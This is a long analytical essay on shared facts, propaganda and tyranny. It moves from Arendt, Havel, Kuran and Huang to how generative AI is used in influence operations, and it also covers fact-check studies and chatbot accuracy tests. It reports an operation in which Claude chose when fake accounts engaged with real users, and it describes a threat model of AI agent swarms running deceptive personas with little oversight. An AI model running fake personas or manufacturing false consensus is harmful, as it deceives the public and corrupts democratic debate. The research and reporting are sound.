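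"Coercive" is partly a metaphor here, since evidence that Germany invaded Belgium may compel belief without threatening or imprisoning anyone. The danger comes from people who claim that possessing the truth gives them authority over others, as Plato's philosopher-kings would. Arendt's answer was to keep facts few and leave the rest to opinion. She noted that by writing "We hold these truths to be self-evident", Jefferson conceded that human equality needs agreement. In the custody case, it is a fact that the officers beat the man to death. Whether to disband their unit is a matter of opinion, so an official who says that "the facts" require it is claiming too much.

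The American philosopher Richard Rorty, one of Williams's main targets, thought that democracy did not need a philosophical commitment to truth. According to the Washington Examiner's *Truth Will Out*, he urged people to stop "fussing" about truth and attend to solidarity and democracy. In his London Review of Books review of Williams's book, Rorty argued that seeking the truth is in practice the same as seeking beliefs we can justify to one another. Williams had objected that brainwashing also produces agreement. Rorty replied that we argue about which methods of persuasion are good, just as we argue about everything else, and that philosophers have no neutral position from which to settle those arguments.

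This dispute makes less difference to the dead man's family than one might expect. Rorty agreed that much of what is best in the modern West depends on strictly separating truth-seeking from wishful thinking, so he would presumably want the independent post-mortem as much as Williams did. They might differ if a careful inquiry honestly concluded that the man died of a heart attack. Williams could say that the inquiry was wrong, whereas Rorty would have to say something like "a better inquiry would have persuaded us otherwise". The family would surely prefer Williams's answer, but neither answer would get the case reopened without new evidence.

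Rorty's position suggests a more modest version of the claim about shared facts. Democracies survive enormous disagreement, including disagreement about facts, because people accept procedures for settling it. But those procedures can settle disagreements only if citizens who agree about nothing else still know who won the election, what the court decided and whether the minister obeyed.

Procedures also need people who answer for them. In *Truth, text, and technology*, Becker (2026) argues that the effect of large language models on the relationship between citizens and the texts of their institutions is a more serious threat than misinformation. She thinks accountable people must write and interpret those texts. If the coroner had signed a chatbot's report without reading it, the family's lawyer could not usefully question her about it, even if every sentence was correct.

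The argument that limiting power depends on shared facts needs only a comparison between places where people can check official claims and places where they cannot. Some critics complain that talk of losing shared facts assumes a truthful past that never existed. Arendt and Williams agreed that there was no such past. Arendt began her essay by saying that truth and politics have always been on rather bad terms, and according to openDemocracy's *Hannah Arendt and the politics of truth*, she denied that they share any common ground. Williams accepted that some newspapers once gave more space to serious news, but he added that the states in question were far from fully democratic and that many people did not read those papers.

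States with accurate information also coerce people, sometimes more efficiently. The tsar's secret police reportedly kept a large card for each suspect, with red circles around his name for political friends, green for other acquaintances and brown for people his friends knew. Arendt thought the totalitarian police dreamed of one such map for the whole population. Better records made the police more dangerous, whereas shared facts limit power when citizens know what the government does.

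### Cause, condition or result

Arendt's writings contain evidence that the loss of shared facts can be both a cause and a result of tyranny. In one passage, she describes totalitarian leaders exploiting masses who already believed "everything and nothing", which makes cynicism a condition that helps tyrants rise. In "Lying in Politics", people stop caring about truth because they fear for their lives, so the loss is a result of terror. She wrote that isolation, the state in which people cannot act together, may be the beginning of terror, is certainly its most fertile ground and is always its result. Much the same could be true of losing shared facts.

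The destruction of shared facts is easiest to document as a result of arbitrary power. Stalin could rewrite history because he already controlled the publishers, the archives and the police. Arendt thought that erasing the German invasion of Belgium from the record would take a monopoly of power over the entire civilised world. This evidence suggests that the worst destruction of facts mostly follows arbitrary power, but then helps to preserve that power because later opponents have nothing to cite.

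Vietnam is better evidence that deception can weaken a check on power before other institutions break down. American courts and newspapers were working normally in August 1964, when Congress authorised the use of force after the reported attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin. Arendt's essay notes that the enemy knew all the facts about the incident while the Senate's Foreign Relations Committee knew none. The deception weakened an important check on the president by misleading one committee, without any general collapse of trust, and Congress repealed the resolution in 1971. The case supports the limited claim that lying to a body that checks power can free a ruler from that check for some years.

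There is less evidence that public confusion alone can produce arbitrary power. More plausibly, it helps a ruler who already commands the police. Generative AI may change who can create that confusion. Erasing a record still takes power like Stalin's, but a few people with a laptop can now circulate convincing forgeries alongside a genuine post-mortem report.

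## Why do rulers lie when few people believe them?

Forgers need somebody to believe them, but governments with plenty of police have often spent heavily on claims that hardly anyone believed. Klemperer's neighbours, for example, heard the official tributes at a general's funeral and concluded that Hitler had got rid of him. Several writers who lived under such governments, or studied them, have argued that these lies helped rulers even when they deceived few people.

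### The greengrocer and the premier pharmacist

Havel (1978), in *Power of the Powerless*, imagined a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a poster in his window with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" Head office sent him the poster with the vegetables. He has probably never thought about how the workers of the world might unite. A customer who stops at the window could say whether he has tomatoes but probably wouldn't remember the poster. The greengrocer puts it up because everyone does, and because refusing could get him into trouble.

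Havel asks why anyone would require a poster that nobody reads. He answers that similar slogans hang on lamp posts, noticeboards and office walls all over town. People ignore each one but are well aware of the whole, which he calls a panorama. It shows them what everyone else is doing and what they had better do themselves. The customer may have hung a slogan in her own office an hour earlier. She and the greengrocer have each made it harder for the other to refuse to hang one, though neither has persuaded the other of anything. Havel wrote that people need not believe the official story, but "they must behave as though they did".

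The greengrocer's slogan is only an exhortation, so it is not false. The falsehood is his pretence that he means it. Havel thought this pretence also made obedience easier to bear. The greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign that read "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", but with the actual slogan he can ask what is wrong with workers uniting.

Official rhetoric in Syria under Hafez al-Assad called him, among other things, the country's premier pharmacist. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen argued that Syrians acted "as if" they revered him, and that the absurdity of the claims was useful to the regime. Repeating a ridiculous claim shows that a person will say what he is told, whereas someone who repeats a plausible claim may simply believe it. She recounts a story about an officer who visited a regiment and ordered the soldiers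 to describe their dreams of the night before. One after another they reported glorious visions of the leader, though presumably nobody present believed them. A soldier she calls M gave an obscene answer, and his superiors had him beaten and discharged.

All this is coercion in the narrow sense, because threats enforce it. In Havel's story, a greengrocer who stops cooperating loses his post as manager, part of his pay, his holiday in Bulgaria and perhaps his children's place in higher education. Without those penalties he could leave the poster in its box. Syrians also knew that Assad's forces had killed thousands of people in the city of Hama in 1982, and observation could not establish how many of them would have obeyed without the portraits and the chants. Havel and Wedeen explain well how a regime can get more obedience from limited punishment by getting its subjects to put pressure on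 one another, but they do not show that lies can subdue people on their own.

### Ten people and a protest

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explained how this affects an opposition. He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure.

Suppose ten people dislike the government but differ in how many others must be protesting before they dare to join. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person goes out alone. The second sees one protester and joins, which makes two, so the third joins, and eventually all ten are in the street.

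If the second person's threshold rises from one to two, the first person still goes out, but nobody is willing to join a single protester, so he stands alone. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten people dislike the government as much as before. A pollster who somehow got honest answers from both groups would find them almost identical.

Public lies can make this kind of difference because the number of protesters someone wants to see before she joins them depends partly on how many of the people still indoors she thinks are on her side. If every window in the street has a portrait of the president, the second person may guess that most of her neighbours are loyal and decide to wait for one more protester. The portrait in her own window misleads the neighbours in the same way. The portraits give them all false beliefs about each other, though not about the president.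 Even those who suspect that the others are pretending cannot be sure that the others suspect it of them. The same lack of common knowledge kept the hospital patients apart, but here the neighbours help to cause it by displaying the portraits.

Havel believed that one greengrocer who took down his poster would threaten the entire system, because living within a lie works only if everybody does it. In the ten-person example, he is right only if the next person is willing to act once one other person has. The Czechoslovak government imprisoned Havel in 1979 and stayed in power for another ten years.

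When it fell, it fell within weeks, as one would expect from Kuran's theory. Kuran argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including dissidents, because so many people had hidden what they wanted. They had hidden it from their rulers too. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a rally organised by his own party. Part of the crowd began to jeer on live television, and he fled the next day.

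The theory is much better at explaining such events than at predicting them. Nobody can observe people's thresholds beforehand, so almost any outcome will fit some set of them. Protest had also become safer by 1989. Havel notes in his essay that the armies of the Soviet bloc could put down a crisis in any one member country, but by 1989 Moscow had made it fairly clear that it would not send troops. People may have become braver for that reason, without learning anything new about their neighbours' opinions.

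Generative AI might supply part of Havel's panorama of loyalty by filling social media with invented citizens who praise the government. Readers who took them for real people would overestimate how many of their neighbours were loyal. But once readers knew that such accounts were common, they would learn very little from online praise about whether their neighbours were loyal. The poster in the window of Havel's greengrocer would remain better evidence of compliance, since everybody knows whose shop it is.

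### Propaganda as a show of strength

Trajan's Column in Rome has 184 carved scenes of the emperor's conquests, and nobody on the ground can make out most of them. The historian Paul Veyne thought that the column impressed Romans by its sheer excess, whether or not they could follow the story. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post, uses his example to introduce the work of Haifeng Huang, a political scientist who has applied similar reasoning to China. Chinese viewers often ridicule the state's main television news programme, but Huang argues that they also see that a government must be well organised to put it on screens across the country at seven every evening, and that this makes them less willing to challenge it.

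The conclusion is sound only if a weak government could not afford the same display. A campaign must be worth its cost to a strong government and not worth it to a weak one:

cost to strong < benefit < cost to weak

Suppose a government gains 10 units if the public thinks it is strong. A propaganda campaign costs a strong government 4 units and a weak one 15, perhaps because the weak government's officials ignore orders unless someone bribes or threatens each of them. A strong government that runs the campaign comes out 6 ahead, while a weak one would lose 5 and so doesn't run one. Anyone who sees the campaign can therefore infer that the government is strong, however silly the content.

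The same arithmetic suggests how cheap AI might affect such displays, though Huang's model is not about generative AI. If the costs fell to 1 for the strong government and 4 for the weak one, the strong government would gain 9 from a campaign and the weak one 6, so both would run one and the public could no longer tell them apart. A citizen who thought her government was equally likely to be strong or weak should still think so after seeing the posters. Because the campaign leaves her only half convinced, its benefit may shrink, say to 5. The weak government would still spend 4 on a campaign, since staying silent would now reveal its weakness.

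This is an inference from the model, and governments have ways around it. If a campaign three times as large costs three times as much, the costs become 3 and 12, and the weak government again runs no campaign. Cheap AI might therefore produce much more propaganda without making it less informative. A strong government could also rely on displays whose cost AI barely lowers, such as filling a square with people. Only a government with real power can make every newspaper print a poem in praise of the leader, even if AI makes the poem cheap to write.

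Huang's first evidence came from a Chinese university that required students to take political education courses. Only 8% of those he surveyed said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. According to the blog post, students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than the others, but they were less willing to take part in dissent and more likely to believe the government was strong. The blogger is unsure why. Able students might judge the government's strength more accurately, though Huang partly addressed this by controlling for academic standing. Students who pay attention in dull compulsory classes may also be more cautious people.

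An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who sees the propaganda. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working website in April 2016 and divided them at random into four groups. One group read a gushing poem about Xi Jinping by an editor at the state news agency. Another read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised the government. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with the state broadcaster's New Year gala, which Chinese viewers had widely mocked. The fourth, a control group, read no propaganda.

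Overall, the people who had read propaganda had a worse opinion of the country and its government than the control group, and they were more interested in moving abroad. They were also less willing to protest, by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang asked about protest using a familiar code word, "collective walk". The gala report was the blandest of the texts and barely changed opinions of the government, but willingness to protest was still about 0.06 lower in that group, though this difference was only marginally statistically significant.

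These effects on what people said they would do were small, and Huang measured them immediately after people read the texts. He doesn't report how strong participants thought the government was, so it remains an inference that the propaganda worked by signaling strength. The editorial against Ren may have worked simply as a threat. Participants do not seem to have been merely hiding their opinions, though, because then they would have praised the government more after reading propaganda, and they praised it less. Huang expects crude propaganda to keep people quiet in the short run but reduce their goodwill, which leaves a government more vulnerable if its power weakens.

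### Rulers who need people to believe them

Economist Sergei Guriev and political scientist Daniel Treisman (2019) think that many recent dictators instead stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. In their model, from *Informational Autocrats*, a small educated elite can tell whether the ruler is competent, while everyone else has to guess from living standards and the news. An incompetent ruler survives by bribing or censoring the elite so that the public never finds out. Beating up demonstrators would spoil the impression of competence, and so would censorship that the public noticed.

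Guriev and Treisman collected records on leaders who came to power in non-democracies after 1945 and lasted at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% in the 1970s group to 16% in the 2000s group. Human rights monitoring improved over this period, which should have made later rulers look worse, so the decline is probably real.

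Guriev and Treisman also compared leaders' speeches. Words connected with violence made up 1.41% of the public speeches of dictators such as Stalin and Franco, but only 0.51% for informational autocrats such as Hugo Chávez and Lee Kuan Yew, who talked about the economy and public services much as democratic leaders do. This is weaker evidence than the figures on killings, because it covers only five informational autocrats, chosen partly for their low levels of repression.

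Guriev and Treisman's evidence that the public is deceived comes from Gallup polls conducted between 2006 and 2017. In authoritarian countries, people with a university education approved of their leaders less than other people did. Where the press was least free, they were also up to almost 8 percentage points less likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. Guriev and Treisman conclude that the elite notices deception that the public misses. Kuran's work suggests that less educated people might instead be giving safer answers because they have more to fear from pollsters. Guriev and Treisman acknowledge that polling is difficult in unfree countries, but point out that most experts think Putin, Erdoğan and Chávez were each genuinely popular for long periods.

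Guriev and Treisman's view directly conflicts with the ten-person example, in which everybody dislikes the government. They object to the common assumption that citizens detest such rulers and merely fail to coordinate, writing that "many do not want to" resist. If they are right, a survey revealing everyone's true opinion would not bring such a ruler down, but proof of his incompetence or crimes might. In 2000 a tape that apparently implicated President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine in the killing of a journalist set off demonstrations that eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

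Informational autocrats acquire a good deal of arbitrary power while using less coercion, although the argument about falsehood and power tends to treat the two as one. But this restraint may not last, because a ruler whom the public stops believing can go back to using fear. Guriev and Treisman note that Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016. Their data end between 2015 and 2017, and since 2022 Russian courts have imprisoned people for what they said about the war in Ukraine.

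### The firehose of falsehood

Russia poses another problem for this theory because much of its propaganda has been easy to see through. In July 2014 a Russian-supplied missile, fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists, brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Russian officials and state media blamed a Ukrainian fighter jet, and also a Ukrainian missile launcher on the ground. State television showed a satellite picture of the supposed jet, but the aircraft were out of scale and others soon exposed the picture as a fake. Another story was that the airliner had been full of corpses before it took off.

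Paul and Matthews (2016), in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, a report for the RAND Corporation, describe this style as high in volume, spread over many channels, rapid, and indifferent to the truth. They think it persuades people despite its contradictions. They cite psychological research on, for example, people's readiness to accept claims they have heard before or from several sources. Their review, which was not meant to be exhaustive, covers general studies of persuasion. These studies provide only indirect evidence because they did not measure how Russian broadcasts affected viewers.

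Theories of persuasion also have trouble explaining why the lies were so careless. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that such theories imply a mix of fact and fiction, which keeps the audience listening, and that Russian state media did not do this on Ukraine. In the paper's own model, censorship and repression coexist in the same regime, whereas Guriev and Treisman treat manipulation largely as a replacement for violence.

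The stories about Flight 17 may have been meant to spread distrust rather than to convince anyone. A viewer who catches state television in a lie may decide that all broadcasters lie, and so discount an accurate foreign report. For a government whose missile has just killed 298 people, this is nearly as useful as being believed. Arendt expected constant lying to produce this kind of cynicism. It requires an audience that already suspects everyone, because more trusting viewers would switch to another channel.

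These explanations make conflicting predictions that researchers could test. If crude propaganda persuades, people who see more of it should approve of the government more, but Huang found that they approved less. If the propaganda signals strength, they should think the government more powerful. If it spreads cynicism, they should trust independent news less. Guriev and Treisman would expect propaganda to fail as soon as people recognised it, but in Huang's experiment people seem to have recognised it and still became less willing to protest.

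These accounts may conflict partly because they concern different audiences. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) describes the Russian campaign as aimed at the West, where Putin didn't need anyone to think he managed the Russian economy well. Even within one country, the same broadcast might reassure a ruler's supporters and discourage his opponents.

Under each explanation, a ruler would want something different from generative AI. An informational autocrat would want fakes that people believe and cannot trace to him. A ruler who relies on displays of strength would want his name on the content, but he would gain little from it because any rival could make it just as easily. For a ruler who only needs people to give up on finding out what happened, many mediocre fakes would be enough.

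## How does generative AI produce and spread falsehood?

Someone who wants to spread a fake has to write the claim or forge the recording, attach it to a plausible source and get it in front of people. Generative AI has greatly reduced the work of writing and forging, and it makes plausible sources easy to invent. It has helped much less with finding an audience, at least in the operations that researchers and AI companies have exposed so far.

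Chatbots also produce falsehoods without being asked to. These errors are misinformation but not disinformation, and they mostly reach people individually, in private answers.

### Making the claim

Suppose a foreign government wants voters to believe that the health minister has hidden the true waiting list. Twenty years ago it would have needed a fluent writer, a forger and a good mimic. Now a language model can write and translate an article, an image generator can forge a photograph of a secret file, and other software can imitate the minister's voice.

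AI-generated fakes often have flaws. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks by the charity Full Fact and found that glitches helped expose the fake in 68. One picture showed a soldier with three hands. Fact-checkers can often find the genuine footage behind a fake video and compare the two. Audio on its own is harder to check, because they may be unable to tell whether a voice came from software or a skilled impersonator.

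The best evidence of what AI changes for a propagandist comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the site copied stories word for word, mostly from a few very partisan outlets, and changed little except the name of the source. Then it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change partly because the site published some of the model's notes by mistake. These included a comment that an article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. They also included a score of 75 for a story's importance, so the operators seem to have used AI to choose stories too.

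After the site began using AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. The site had probably been short of suitable stories rather than writers, since copying a story costs almost nothing but few outlets published articles with the slant it wanted. AI could add that slant to mainstream reports and translate Russian ones. The range of topics also widened, with much more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Wack and colleagues could not see what the operation spent or rule out other internal changes at the same time. In their survey of 880 Americans, readers found the site about as credible after the change as before.

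The rewritten articles kept the facts and quotations of the originals, which makes many of them closer to palters (true statements used to mislead) than to lies. A fact-checker who picked DC Weekly articles at random might have found little to correct. The rewritten articles probably served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

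### Inventing someone to say it

OpenAI's February 2026 report on accounts it had banned, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a user, probably in Russia, who generated articles about African politics. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but Godsin's articles reached more readers through news websites in several African countries that published them.

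Another Russian operation promoted a think tank called the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website were plagiarized from work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts about the institute, which typically got few views. Their Telegram channels did better, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

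Operators can also invent ordinary people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They posted comments and cartoons about data centres raising household electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news reports. A reader could have had accurate beliefs about electricity prices and been misled only about who was complaining. Such false beliefs matter in Kuran's account of protest, in which people act on what they think their neighbours want. OpenAI, which is not a neutral source on a campaign against its own industry, reported that most of the posts attracted little or no engagement.

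### What cheaper production is worth

Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election, needed a staff of 400 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is only about two and a half items per person a week, so either the count omits much of their work or writing was a small part of the job.

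In this example, which uses invented figures, an operation wants 1,000 short posts a week. Human writers produce ten an hour and earn $10 an hour, so the posts cost $1,000. With AI, each post costs a tenth of a cent, and someone spends ten hours checking them. Either way, the operation spends another $2,000 a week buying and running accounts and replacing those that platforms ban. The accounts have 1,000 real followers, who each look at ten of the posts a week, for a total of 10,000 views.

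| | Posts | Production | Accounts | Total | Views | Cost per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 10,000 | 30 cents |
| AI | 1,000 | $101 | $2,000 | $2,101 | 10,000 | 21 cents |
| AI, more posts | 100,000 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 | 10,000 | 22 cents |

AI cuts production costs by about 90% but the cost per view by only 30%. Publishing a hundred times as many posts brings no extra views, because the publisher's followers were already reading as much as they wanted.

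The example assumes that extra posts don't attract extra followers, which is sometimes false. But one real case closely resembles it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 and came from an account with 827. Six tweets are too few to measure anything precisely, and their wording differed, but it's hard to believe that wording explains so large a gap.

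The same user asked ChatGPT to work on plans for covert campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The plans included recruiting local agents and organising large events, and AI-generated text does little to reduce those costs. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) argue in *Industrialized Deception* that computing power has replaced human labour as the constraint on disinformation campaigns, but neither is the main constraint for an operation that has no audience.

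Attention matters much less when the aim is to hurt a particular person. The February report also describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These apparently involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister later that month. The campaign seems to have gone ahead anyway, but it flopped. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

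Other tactics in the user's reports did not need a large audience. Operators circulated a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. They claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for his name turned up impostor accounts. The user also described impersonating American officials to intimidate critics. These tactics are much closer to coercion than the ignored videos were, and view counts would not measure their effect.

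These reports probably give an incomplete picture of how many people the operations reach. AI companies can describe only the operations they catch, and the successful ones may be better at hiding. The Chinese user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, which an operator can run on its own computers, where no American company will see the prompts. But a campaign that reached millions of people would have to be public, so journalists and researchers could also find it.

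### From writing tool to swarm

In most of these cases, people ran the accounts and AI wrote the posts. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a commercial operation in which Claude also decided when fake accounts would comment on, like or re-share real users' posts. The operation used more than 100 fake accounts and reached tens of thousands of genuine ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns, but Anthropic had not confirmed that a state was behind them. Such attempts have continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

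*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, describes a threat that may come next. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One person could in principle run thousands of them.

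Platforms often detect fake networks by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. Many older campaigns repeated a single message because repetition makes a claim seem truer. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers how AI could strengthen this repetition across many accounts. A swarm of AI-run accounts could vary its wording, slang and posting times, and test many versions of a message to see which got the best response.

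Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. Suppose a patient reads twenty comments, apparently from nurses, relatives and a retired hospital manager, saying that the minister's waiting list is fraudulent. The comments would be fairly strong evidence if these people had each reached that conclusion separately, but they are at best one person's opinion if a single operator wrote them all. The patient cannot easily tell the difference, and if she repeats the claim, her friends will count her as another independent source.

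The paper presents these harms as conditional. It cites the limited reach of the Russian agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. It argues that human labour limited how quickly such operations could adapt, and that AI may remove this limit. That is plausible. A persona that spent a year giving sensible gardening advice could earn real followers, which would raise the number of views in the example above. But rival swarms would compete for the same readers. The paper also predicts that people whose feeds fill with AI posts may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Existing audiences would then be even more valuable.

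### Fakes that real people pass on

Those audiences often belong to people with no connection to any operation. In early March 2026, days after the first Israeli and American strikes on Iran, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles destroying buildings in Tel Aviv. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that hundreds of accounts shared the video, that tens of thousands of people watched it, and that it was one of hundreds of AI-generated videos that flooded X during the war. Whoever made it did not need to invent a persona like Dr Godsin, because a real diplomat had made it more credible by sharing it.

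This kind of fake works well in wartime because most of the audience is far away. Full Fact checked a fake picture that showed the Burj Khalifa, the skyscraper in Dubai, on fire after an Iranian attack. People in Dubai knew it was false. Those who believed it were mostly abroad, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that these people could do little of consequence based on it.

The same study includes an AI-generated picture of masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital, which Elon Musk shared and got more than 1.7 million views. A retired American general shared an AI-altered image of US security forces shooting Alex Pretti, a protester, in Minneapolis, and that post alone got more than 9 million views. Both figures are far higher than any OpenAI reported for the invented Americans.

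### What 112 British cases show

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, from Full Fact and the University of Westminster, collected fact checks published between January 2025 and March 2026 that raised the possibility of AI involvement. Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24% of Full Fact's output, up from 8% a year earlier. But fact-checkers were unequivocal that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, and called it almost certain in 13 more. Like the European fact-checkers' briefs, the sample cannot show how common AI fakes are.

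Politics was the most common subject, appearing in 71 cases. Many videos imitated the voice of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing, for example, a limit of two flights a year. Pro-Reform UK accounts made or shared some of the political material, but other creators probably wanted the money that platforms pay for popular posts. Someone who fakes a prime minister's speech for advertising revenue, and doesn't care whether viewers believe it, resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter more than a conventional propagandist.

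To assess harm, the researchers asked whether each claim was substantially false, whether acting on it would matter, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people had the means and motive to act. They found a potential for specific harm in 46 cases and little or none in 66. The harmless cases failed the test for different reasons:

- 17 were only narrowly inaccurate, such as a fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody when he really was in American custody.
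- 19 were about something inconsequential, such as a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires.
- 24 did not convince enough people. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage got 1.8 million views, but most of the responses were sceptical.
- 6 convinced people who could not or would not do anything harmful as a result.

View counts were a poor guide to harm. Of the 112 items, 22 got at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK got only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. A scam can also succeed with a very small audience. One fake article claimed that the financial expert Martin Lewis had been arrested for promoting a cryptocurrency platform, and some of the people who responded to it seemed ready to sign up.

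The study assessed only potential harm. The researchers did not measure riots, illnesses or changes in opinion, and they say that proving such effects would take further research. They also assume, without having observed it, that every substantially false item adds to public distrust. The study is more convincing about the harmless cases, since a claim that almost nobody believed is unlikely to have misled many people. Its sample also contains plenty of fakes with large audiences, so scarce attention limits most producers of falsehood but not all of them.

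### Errors that nobody ordered

A chatbot can give a false answer about the news even when the user wants the truth and nobody has tried to interfere. The model may rely on training data that predates the event, or its search may return an old or unreliable page. The model may also misread a good source or fill a gap with a plausible detail. Breaking news is especially difficult because people most want to know what happened when there is little reliable text to draw on.

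The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a large test of chatbot answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Poor sourcing was the most common serious fault, affecting 31% of answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The broadcasters collected the answers from the free versions of the chatbots in the early summer of 2025. Much more capable models have since replaced those versions, so the figures are a baseline for 2025, not an estimate of current error rates.

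Chatbots can also misidentify other people's fakes as genuine. After a knife attack on a train in eastern England in November 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, and Google's AI summaries both identified AI-generated pictures as real images of the attack. Someone who used either tool to check the pictures would have become more confident that they were real.

Only two of the 112 British cases featured text from a chatbot. The number is probably low because fact-checkers look for claims that circulate publicly, and most chatbot answers have one reader. An answer with one reader can still affect public decisions. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police apologised because his force had used an AI error to help justify banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Nobody had set out to deceive the police, and the false information affected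 what they did without followers, fake accounts or views.

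## Does AI-generated falsehood change beliefs?

Experiments can measure how AI-generated falsehood affects beliefs more directly than view counts or the occasional apology from a police chief, which reveal little about its general effect. Since late 2024, these experiments have involved more than 100,000 people. In some, researchers ask people how credible a false item seems. In others, they measure a belief, show people an argument and measure the belief again. Credibility ratings alone cannot show that people changed their minds, since they may find a fake report credible because it repeats what they already thought.

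### How credible people find AI-written news

In 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, published a meta-analysis pooling 60 experimental effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. According to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people in more recent studies found false AI-generated text more accurate and credible, but were more sceptical of fake visuals, including deepfakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, think the public learned to be suspicious from crude pictures of people with seven fingers, a visible kind of error that text doesn't have.

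These trends come from comparing different studies, so they may partly reflect what researchers chose to show people. Scepticism about visuals could also fade as image generators stop making obvious mistakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while the models change within months, and that most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe.

*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) contradicts their claim that people now often find false AI text more credible than the truth. Stefkovics and Gere surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person judged eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Half were false, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had produced half of the true items and half of the false ones. People rated 57% of the true items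 as mostly or completely real, but only 34% of the false ones. Authorship mattered much less: they rated 47% of the AI items and 44% of the human ones as real. People believed false AI items slightly more often than false human ones, but clearly less often than true items of either kind.

For the false stories in this survey, the researchers gave GPT-4o existing headlines and asked for a short text and a picture to go with each, so they tested how well AI presents falsehoods rather than invents them. They also left out clues that readers normally use, such as the name of the outlet.

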